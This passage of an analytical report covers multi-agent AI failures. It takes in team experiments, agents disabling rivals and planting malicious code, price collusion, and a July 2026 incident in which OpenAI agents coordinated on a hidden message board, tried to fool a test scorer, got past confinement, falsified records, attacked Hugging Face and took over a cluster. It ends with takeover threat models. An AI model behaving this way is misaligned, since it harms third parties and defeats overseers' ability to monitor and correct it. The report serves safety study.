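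A lack of trust between agents can also lead to a worse outcome. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two nations whose agents detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both agents wait for their governments, each nation gets 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent does best by matching what the other does, so both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes. A credible promise to wait would be enough for both to wait, but not in the advertising example, where agent 1 would act even if it were certain that agent 2 would wait.

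### Teams with one principal

Language-model agents do not usually calculate payoffs this way. In experiments on teams working for one principal, failures come mostly from how the team divides its work.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of AI agents with a single agent running the same model on 12 tasks. In each task, the most profitable answer was likely to be unethical. Two tasks involved writing software, and the other ten involved writing consultancy proposals based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. One of these was to propose how a regional bank could increase its profits. In the case behind it, Countrywide Financial had done this through discriminatory lending, which led to a $335 million settlement. An AI grader scored each proposal for business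 value and for how well it followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' work scored higher on business value and lower on ethics than the single agents' work. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams agreed, giving the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' proposals. Single agents refused the work more often, but refusals accounted for only about 22% of the gap in the grader's scores.

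The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering ethics. When some agents objected, others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. When an agent works alone, its refusal ends the job, but in these teams a refusal only removed one contributor, and the agents that had not objected produced the final proposal.

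Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, followed up this work with five Claude models, some newer and some older, and tried to find the cause. In their main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 patients used to test the program had sepsis and the budget was enough to treat only 14. The agents had to choose between saving lives and staying within budget.

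In some runs, one agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model, that could not message one another. The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted a model's gap on one task from its gap on the other.

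Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. In the team runs, agents were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to notice that it was sending sick patients home. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. Some passed the problem to a colleague, some argued that it did not need fixing, and some said nothing. Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work without permission can also do harm, but if every agent stays within its task, none takes responsibility for the overall result.

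Srinivasan and colleagues compared 1,054 runs to estimate how much this mattered. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams. After allowing for whether any agent tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. These behaviours account statistically for 84% of the gap, but they may not have caused all of it, because the researchers observed them rather than assigning them at random. Another Claude model also labelled the behaviours from the transcripts, knowing how each run had turned out. On the news task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

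The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and to make one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back into the range of single agents for all the models. On the news task, teams nearly matched single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind. The safety lead made testing and fixing more common. The written requirements hardly affected either, and apparently helped by making each programmer more cautious.

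Several familiar remedies were unreliable. Having agents review one another's code did not close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The remedy that worked was giving one agent the duty to look at the whole system and the power to change it.

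### Agents with different principals

A team can have a safety lead because its principal has the authority to appoint one. When agents serve different people, there may be no one with that authority.

Anthropic tested a simple case of this, based on behaviour it had seen in actual use. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies had any information about the others. Each instruction would have been harmless if only one agent had been working on the program.

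All the models Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent locking the others out or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

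Agents sometimes behaved badly even in runs that ended in a truce. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access. In several others, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between their programming languages. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then abandoned what their users had asked for. In many of the peaceful runs the agents asked a human to step in, but in these contests they made the decision themselves.

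Agents can also do badly without any hostility. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied groups in which each agent served a different user and all the users needed the same limited resource. They compared these groups with a coordinator, a single agent that received every user's request. The experiments used up to five recent models and 77 scenarios in four settings. In one, researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers had to get their changes into a shared project before a deadline, and in a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. The table gives results for two Claude models when the agents could communicate.

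| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software deadline (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic (urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked) | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group order or booking, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

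The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, especially in larger groups. Among Sonnet 5 agents, 66% took some action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. Agents running on OpenAI and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, so a developer who looked only at the group's total output might prefer agents that interfere with other users' work.

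The personal assistants often had trouble with timing. The user's request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent placed the order before reading it. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message one another and relied on shared patient notes.

These results mostly show poor service, and a missed food order is far less serious than a catastrophe. The comparison also favors the coordinator, which sees every request from the start. But missing information was only part of the problem. Opus 5 agents failed to book some clinic patients in time when the patients' details arrived over several calls. For 80% of these unbooked patients, an agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the run.

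### Collusion and the value of the next round

Agents with different principals can also cooperate when they should compete. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each sold the same product, bought it at the same wholesale price, and tried to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Each agent was doing what a seller might want, but their collusion harmed customers.

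A small calculation shows how collusion can last without a binding agreement. Suppose two agents set prices repeatedly, with no known final round. If both keep prices high, each earns 10 a round. An agent that undercuts the other earns 18 once, but from then on both compete and each earns 4 a round. Let δ be the value an agent places on profit in the next round, as a fraction of the same profit now. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 10 next round is worth 9 now.

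Colluding for ever is worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

and undercutting now is worth

18 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

Collusion holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second:

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 18 − 14δ, so

δ ≥ 8/14 ≈ 0.57

Undercutting gains an agent 8 now but loses it 6 in every later round, so the agent has no reason to undercut if it values the next round at 57% or more of the present one.

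Pricing software can change prices many times a day. Money hardly loses value in a few hours, so δ will be close to 1 unless the agent expects the market to change or close soon. Slower detection raises the threshold. If the other agent takes one extra round to notice, undercutting pays 18 twice, so the condition becomes δ² ≥ 8/14 and the threshold is about 76%. Public listings that everyone can read instantly keep the threshold low. More sellers usually raise it, because each gets a smaller share of the high profits. If collusion paid each agent only 6 a round, with the other figures unchanged, the threshold would be 12/14, or 86%.

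The calculation shows when collusion can last, but not that it will begin. Competing in every round is also stable, since no agent gains by raising its price alone. Anthropic saw agents fail to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. Although they could communicate, all the agents chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined their scores. A test of one agent would not have predicted either result.

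### Objections

These settings are artificial. Srinivasan and colleagues made their two targets impossible to meet together, Shen and colleagues chose tasks where misconduct was tempting, and Anthropic gave its agents contradictory orders. A hospital that saw the sepsis results would presumably raise the budget. The size of the gaps is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary teams cause harm. But in the comparisons of teams with single agents, both faced the same task, so artificiality alone does not explain why the teams did worse.

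Safe-looking parts have also added up to something dangerous outside the laboratory. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses a hacking group that used Claude for espionage. The hackers had one agent break the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which they then gave to other agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the tasks as parts of an attack. People planned this attack, so it does not show that a group of agents would do something dangerous without human planning, though hundreds of OpenAI agents did so in July 2026.

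A second objection is that some remedies take little work. A team needs only a short document and a safety lead, and many of the groups with different principals improved as easily. In the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, adding a lead that ranked jobs by value raised Claude groups of four and eight above the coordinator on the computing budget. At the clinic, a few extra instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%. If fixes like these work generally, developers may need better engineering more than they need restraint.

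However, each fix suited one problem. In the personal-assistant setting, giving a lead control of the final order barely helped. Opus 5 agents met the user's request in 47% of runs that had previously failed, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. A rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73%. The researchers could choose the right fix because they had already seen the failure, but the developer of a general-purpose system does not know what tasks its users will choose. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that groups which form on their own may have no one to appoint a lead. Simple fixes are a good answer to the cautious view for teams with one principal, but a weaker one for agents that meet on the open internet.

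Newer models do coordinate better in some ways. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 agents for eight days while they built a working prototype of an operating system. In one Anthropic test, Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce where older models fought. In another, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. When the lies were most frequent, Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the Sonnet models.

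But progress on safety has been uneven. Shen and colleagues found that moving from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 nearly closed the ethics gap on the consultancy and sepsis tasks but left it unchanged on the news task. They found little or no gap with two OpenAI models, although one had low ethics scores even when it worked alone and the other struggled to follow the instructions for working in a team. In experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, which organised the teams somewhat differently, the sepsis gap was large again for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and largest for Mythos Preview. Better coordination may also make collusion easier, so a team that works together well is not necessarily safe.

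Finally, groups can catch errors that a single agent would miss, and large projects in mathematics and security have used agents to check one another's work. If each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a flaw, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance that all three miss it could remain close to 20%.

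Copies that act alike can also overload a shared system. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents all wrote programs that retried up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anderson recommends monitoring a group with a different model from those in it, ideally one from another family. That makes shared mistakes less likely, but a monitor that reads each agent's work separately could still miss harm that appears only in the combined work.

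## How agents meant to work alone came to act together

Researchers grouped agents on purpose in the experiments described so far, but in July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents formed a group that nobody had planned. OpenAI was testing them in separate environments and meant each one to work alone. The agents found a place where they could leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was the principal for all the agents and had the authority to stop them, but it took eleven days to notice what the group was doing.

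Two accounts came out on 26 August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's technical report, which mainly covers the security failures and OpenAI's response to them.

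### Early signs

The agents had begun leaving one another messages two months earlier, during training. OpenAI's technical report traces the first request to 12 May, when an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note asking others to upload it. The note was on a server that OpenAI used to supply agents with software. The next day other agents found notes like this one and began writing their own.

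People at OpenAI saw parts of this. An internal team noticed an agent using the message board in late May, and staff investigating a security alert on 27 June also found the board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. The leaders of the response did not yet understand what the message board meant, and testing resumed on 7 July.

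### Impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well agents can hack. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw does not give an attacker enough control over the program. ExploitGym's developers did not intend this and estimate that it affects 30% to 40% of the tasks.

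OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. According to OpenAI, these made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The other 700 tasks accounted for the remaining 7%, so the ratio between the two rates is

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47

A task that no model had solved was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as any other task. Agents with more time to think were also more likely to join in.

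OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. On the evening of 8 July, one agent decided its task was impossible, noticed signs of other agents at work, and left a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

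Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But some of them had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. METR points out that OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents spent the following days trying to get past this nonexistent check. They had little chance of discovering the mistake, because each agent shut down once it submitted an answer and could not tell the others what had happened.

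### Division of labour

About ten hours after the message board began, a new agent arrived with a much larger budget and the same task as the agent that had started the board. The older agent gave the newcomer its notes. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, mostly aimed at finding a method that every agent could use to fool the scorer. While it was active, it wrote about 10% of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that METR chose at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

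But it was never solely in charge. Other agents ran their own projects, and different coordinators led the attack on Hugging Face. The group also developed rules as it went. An agent could "own" a shared file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, an owner stopped responding and its file disappeared. Another agent had a backup copy but hesitated to overrule the owner, so it looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. In a less careful case, an agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it.

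Towards the end, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. At least 19 agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys. The system worked when agents checked the signatures, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking its signature.

METR believes the group achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. Some experiments needed at least two agents, one to end its run and another to watch. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied. METR also could not tell how much of the coordination helped rather than distracted the agents.

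### Agents that risked their own tasks

Several of the group's experiments were likely to make the agent that ran them fail its own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. When one agent tried to put off an experiment it had agreed to, a recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose and that the result could save hundreds of others. The agent's last recorded reasoning on the matter was that it would keep its promise. Another volunteer ran an experiment that might crash it, and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents became worried and then warned everyone not to repeat the test. METR found that the volunteer's transcript, the record of its reasoning and actions, ends just after the experiment.

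These agents gave up less than it might seem. Many had seen the flag without using the intended flaw and already expected the scorer to disqualify them. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then decided its chances were probably close to zero anyway. Another agent had invented one kind of experiment but cancelled its own version because the risk to its task was too high.

Even so, agents regularly shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and METR saw no sign of agents leaving the common work to others. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, by contrast, agents in a team left problems for someone else to fix. The groups behaved badly in both cases, so a group is not safe just because its agents do their share; its safety depends on what the group is doing.

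### The attack on Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it found a flaw that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. A second agent confirmed the flaw and shared it, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly.

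Agents got past the controls meant to confine them, and some falsified small parts of the records of their own actions. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and downloaded data, including four private code repositories.

Early press reports, including Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, said the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. METR concluded that they mostly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, since they could already calculate the flags. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and METR did not check the classifications in detail. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack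 would help and hoped to find something useful.

The attack slowed before anyone had successfully defended against it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR suspects that something outside the group ended their runs but does not know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had full control of a research computing cluster there. A security alert that day led OpenAI to the group, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

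### Objections within the group

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but very few stopped. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because it had no permission to attack a real company. According to OpenAI, a third agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

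A few agents, however, read the board, judged that the others were doing something unethical, and left. Others stayed but objected to particular actions. One agent asked the group for consent to email a researcher, using an account it had found on a hacked system, to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the email, saying it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. The agents still observed some ethical limits, but applied them inconsistently, since they were already taking part in a cyberattack.

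No agent reported the misconduct to a human. METR had a model search all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered doing so, and found between three and six. Some decided that reporting was not their job, and some saw no way to do it. Others reported their concerns to the message board instead. The agents had no obvious way to contact staff, though a developer could give them one. Still, more than a thousand agents had the opportunity to report and hardly any thought of it, which is a reason not to count on copies of a model to report one another's misconduct.

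### OpenAI's response

OpenAI locked away the research model and stopped all work that used it or models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on its newest models intended for release. As of 26 August, some research had resumed, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

OpenAI now also requires automatic monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or tests. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI improved the monitors with the incident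 in mind. An earlier alert also might not have helped, because staff had seen the message board in May and June and let the agents continue.

OpenAI also plans to reward models in training for stopping when they recognise that a task is broken, and to teach them to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

The public versions of OpenAI's models come with instructions and software that the tested agents did not have. When OpenAI added these in a later experiment, the model's tendency to break into systems outside its task fell more than 100-fold. This is a large improvement for a single agent, but less reassuring for a very large number. If the chance that an agent goes looking for a way out fell from 10% to 0.1%, the expected number doing so among 20,000 agents would fall from 2,000 to 20. The July message board needed only one agent to start it, so a board would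 probably still exist, though with 20 possible members it would be far less dangerous than one with 2,000.

### How far to trust the accounts

OpenAI had reduced its safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and its monitoring did not cover these tests. The incident shows what such agents can do under those conditions, but gives little evidence of how often the public versions would do the same.

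The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and agreed the scope of their work with the company. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the earlier training and the final week, when agents took over OpenAI's cluster. The scope also excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but METR says that it removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except in the places METR marks. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but it stands by its findings.

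METR also had an AI model do most of the reading, which created a more unusual problem. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR gave them to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The analyst agents overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive, and another then suggested that the concern was overstated because the agent had the group's approval. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but could not rule it out.

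METR's basic numbers are much more reliable than its conclusions about why agents joined the attack and how well they worked together. METR had a copy of the message board and traced a random sample of messages, well over 95% of which came from agents whose transcripts it held. But it thinks its analysts may have made the agents look better intentioned and more impressive than they were.

### A smaller case with another company's model

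The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later the same month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with agents based on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of these runs. Agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

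One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to use accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found these instructions and followed them. According to Anderson, the agents that coordinated were copies of Mythos 5.

The sequence resembles the one at OpenAI. The agents had a difficult task and a place that several of them could reach, and one left a note that others acted on. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without breaking the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. The case differs from OpenAI's in that AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, only a few of them coordinated, and AISI found no resulting harm. It is weak evidence about large groups,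 but it suggests that unplanned cooperation is not limited to one OpenAI model.

### Why so many copies misbehaved at once

Anderson argues that the July incident points to the danger of a model that behaves well in most situations but badly in a particular one. If a thousand copies of the model are in that situation, they may all misbehave together. This differs from the danger people often imagine when they discuss dangerous AI, which is a model that pursues a hidden goal in every situation. A safety argument based on evidence that a model has no lasting hidden goal would therefore not cover it.

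He distinguishes two ways it could happen. Misbehaviour might spread from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment, such as a popular website or a company's code, might affect many agents at once. The July incident seems to involve both. The impossible tasks put many agents in the same position, and the agents then got ideas, tools and encouragement from the message board.

It is hard to say how much the agents influenced one another, because those on the board were not typical. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, then at most about 6% of the agents OpenAI launched joined. The 90% who took part in the attack came from this minority. The best evidence of influence is the reasoning of individual agents, such as the one that resumed its attack after another posted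 "GO".

An experiment could separate the two causes by giving copies of the model the same impossible tasks, some with access to the board and some without. METR could not run it because OpenAI had cut off access to the research model, even for its own researchers.

Laboratory studies give some idea of how ideas spread among agents and how to limit that spread. Anderson reports that Papadopoulos and colleagues, in *Mind Viruses* (2026), studied ideas that pass from agent to agent and found the risks easy to reduce at present. He adds that this may be partly because it is hard to invent, for an experiment, an idea that would take hold in a large group. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) studied factual claims and found that giving an agent a simple prior belief could stop it from accepting what others told it. It also found that a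 belief is harder to remove from a group than to keep out.

As a simplified example, suppose each agent accepts a claim if at least 40% of the group accepts it, and otherwise rejects it. If 30% accept the claim at first, they will soon drop it, but if 50% do, everyone else will follow. Keeping the claim out only requires keeping acceptance below 40%. Once the whole group believes it, removing it requires changing the minds of more than 60% of the agents at about the same time.

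One such false belief in the July group was that the scorer would check their methods. It lasted for days and drove most of what they did. We cannot attribute it to peer influence alone, because it came from a published paper that the agents had good reason to trust.

Training probably contributed as well. OpenAI trains its models to hand work to other agents through an official tool. According to its technical report, in rare cases agents without the tool learned during training to cooperate through improvised channels, and training then rewarded them for it. OpenAI believes the habit initially carried over from training with the official tool. In one training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

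That explains why agents talked to one another, but not why they obeyed. According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under a lead agent was an important reason they deferred to others. METR heard a similar suggestion from one researcher but did not investigate it. Anderson thinks this would be the less worrying explanation. Developers can change that training, but if agents have learned more generally that recruiting other agents is a good way to get things done, the behaviour could appear in any capable model.

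### Would such groups become more ambitious?

Anderson also argues that groups like this will tend to have more ambitious aims than the agents they grow out of. He gives three reasons, which he calls formation, drift and selection, and describes the evidence from the July incident as mixed.

Groups form from the agents that look for help. An agent with an ambitious aim needs more resources, so it is more likely to get stuck alone and try to recruit others. As models improve, fewer agents with ordinary aims will get stuck, and the ambitious ones will make up more of any group that forms. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 10,000 agents have ambitious aims and 90 of those get stuck, as do 5% of the other 9,900. If all the stuck agents form one group, about 15% of its 585 members will be ambitious. If better models reduce the 5% to 0.5% but the same 90 ambitious agents still get stuck, the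 ambitious share rises to about 65%.

The same calculation is also reassuring, because the group shrinks from 585 agents to about 140 and the number of ambitious agents in it does not rise. The July agents did look for one another after getting stuck, as the argument predicts. But they got stuck because their tasks were broken, and nothing suggests they had unusually ambitious aims. Broken tasks will keep stopping ordinary agents however capable models become, so this part of the argument is only half supported.

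Drift is the idea that agents' aims change once they form a group. If agents sometimes pick up new goals, the more ambitious goals should spread further because they give agents more reason to seek influence over others. Anderson calls this more speculative and observes that the July group's aim of passing a test stayed modest. He wrote before METR's findings came out and thought the agents were after the answers, but an interest in the scorer is no more ambitious.

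The agents did become willing to do more things for that aim. Within three days, they went from asking for help to breaking into another company. Some stopped thinking about their own tasks and tried to acquire access and credentials that might be generally useful to the group. This could be an early stage of drift, but the main coordinator appeared to lose interest in the attack when its agents found nothing at Hugging Face that would help with the test. A group that had come to want access for its own sake would presumably have kept going. Agents did return to OpenAI's network in the final week, but METR did not study that period, so we do not know what they wanted by then.

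Shutting groups down could select for the ones that are hardest to shut down. Anderson cites the message board that agents rebuilt after OpenAI erased it. He says that OpenAI had not detected the first board, but OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as his article, shows that some staff had. The agent that started the main July board seems to have come up with the idea by itself, with no messages from before the rebuild to guide it. No group had survived, but the model still tended to form one, perhaps because it had trained during the weeks when the first board was in use.

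There is also little sign that the second group was more secretive than the first. Agents tried hard to deceive the automatic scorer and avoid security checks that blocked them, but METR found only rare and weak attempts to hide from people. Selection for secrecy might take many more rounds. A more immediate concern is that agents can pass on their working methods. After 13 July, a later wave of agents found the board and adopted the signature system that earlier agents had invented.

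### Competing interpretations

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR investigators, gave the most alarming assessment. Speaking for herself and not for METR, she wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating by AI agents that was publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She worried that another jump of the same size in the agents' number, cooperation, ambition and willingness to deceive could lead a group of them to establish itself secretly inside an AI company. She expected agents to be capable of this within about six months.

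Cotra's percentage is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring the distance. The incident supports her on numbers and cooperation, but much less on ambition and deception of humans, where she acknowledges the agents were not trying very hard. She replies that a group that did try might not leave such an obvious warning.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says models can now escape technical controls and cooperate in ways no human directed. But it also describes the events as a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that misled agents, in tests without the usual safeguards. On this reading, better security, monitoring and training can prevent a repeat. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins said the company's first announcement, in July, was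 a "PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

Other people object to calling the agents "rogue". One reader suggested to Cotra that the agents were only trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer all helped them do so. This fits the evidence about their aims better than the idea that they were rebelling. But it leaves out that many of the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions, and that by the end some were working for the group at the expense of the tasks OpenAI had given them.

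## From group failure to catastrophe

People regained control of the July agents within two weeks, and the damage was limited. A catastrophe would take much more. Researchers describe three main routes to one: many copies of an AI system could act together against human control, a few people could use many agents for an attack, or people could gradually hand over decisions until they could no longer take them back. Each route needs several things to go wrong in turn, and one step in each looks much less likely than the rest.

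### Copies acting together against human control

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) starts with how AI agents can acquire aims that nobody intended. Developers train agents by rewarding results, and the reward may not capture what the developers want. Even a correct reward can teach the wrong aim. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

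Almost any aim also gives an agent a reason to stop people from switching it off, since an agent that isn't running achieves nothing. Money, computing power and influence are useful for the same reason. From there, the route to catastrophe has roughly four steps:

1. Many copies of a model pursue an aim that conflicts with human control.
2. The copies cooperate and hide what they are doing.
3. They obtain computing power, money or influence that their developer does not control.
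4. They keep it when people try to take it back.

Bengio and colleagues think copies of one system could cooperate easily because they are likely to share goals. They also worry about narrow agents with complementary skills, such as one that can hack and another that can persuade. To gain resources, a system might copy itself across the internet, steal cryptocurrency or pay people to work for it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) add that AI systems that write much of the world's software could plant security flaws in it and exploit them later.

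The last step of the argument is the weakest. Bengio and colleagues accept that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, a rogue AI would depend on human industry for electricity and hardware. A computer worm can run on an ordinary office machine, but a copy of a leading model needs specialised chips, most of which are in data centres that people can switch off. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system could work through people, for example by offering technology to a dictator in return for protection, and suggest that it could also release an engineered virus. But agents that killed the people who run power stations would soon lose their electricity, so releasing a virus would make sense only once they no longer needed people. Until then, they would have to keep many people cooperating, perhaps for years.

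Bengio and colleagues consider it futile to predict exactly how a superintelligent system would defeat people, just as nobody can predict the moves a chess program will use to beat them. The comparison is only partly convincing, because chess players start with equal pieces, whereas people would start with the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. Bengio and colleagues argue that a harm this severe calls for precaution precisely because its likelihood is unknown.

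A single extremely capable system could in principle take all four steps. In a group, each agent needs less ability, and the group can survive losing some members. A bigger group also has more members that might expose it, although hardly any of the July agents considered reporting the others. Having many agents therefore helps most with cooperation and gathering resources. The group still depends on human industry, and in one respect a bigger group depends on it more, because more copies need more chips and electricity.

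### A few people with many agents

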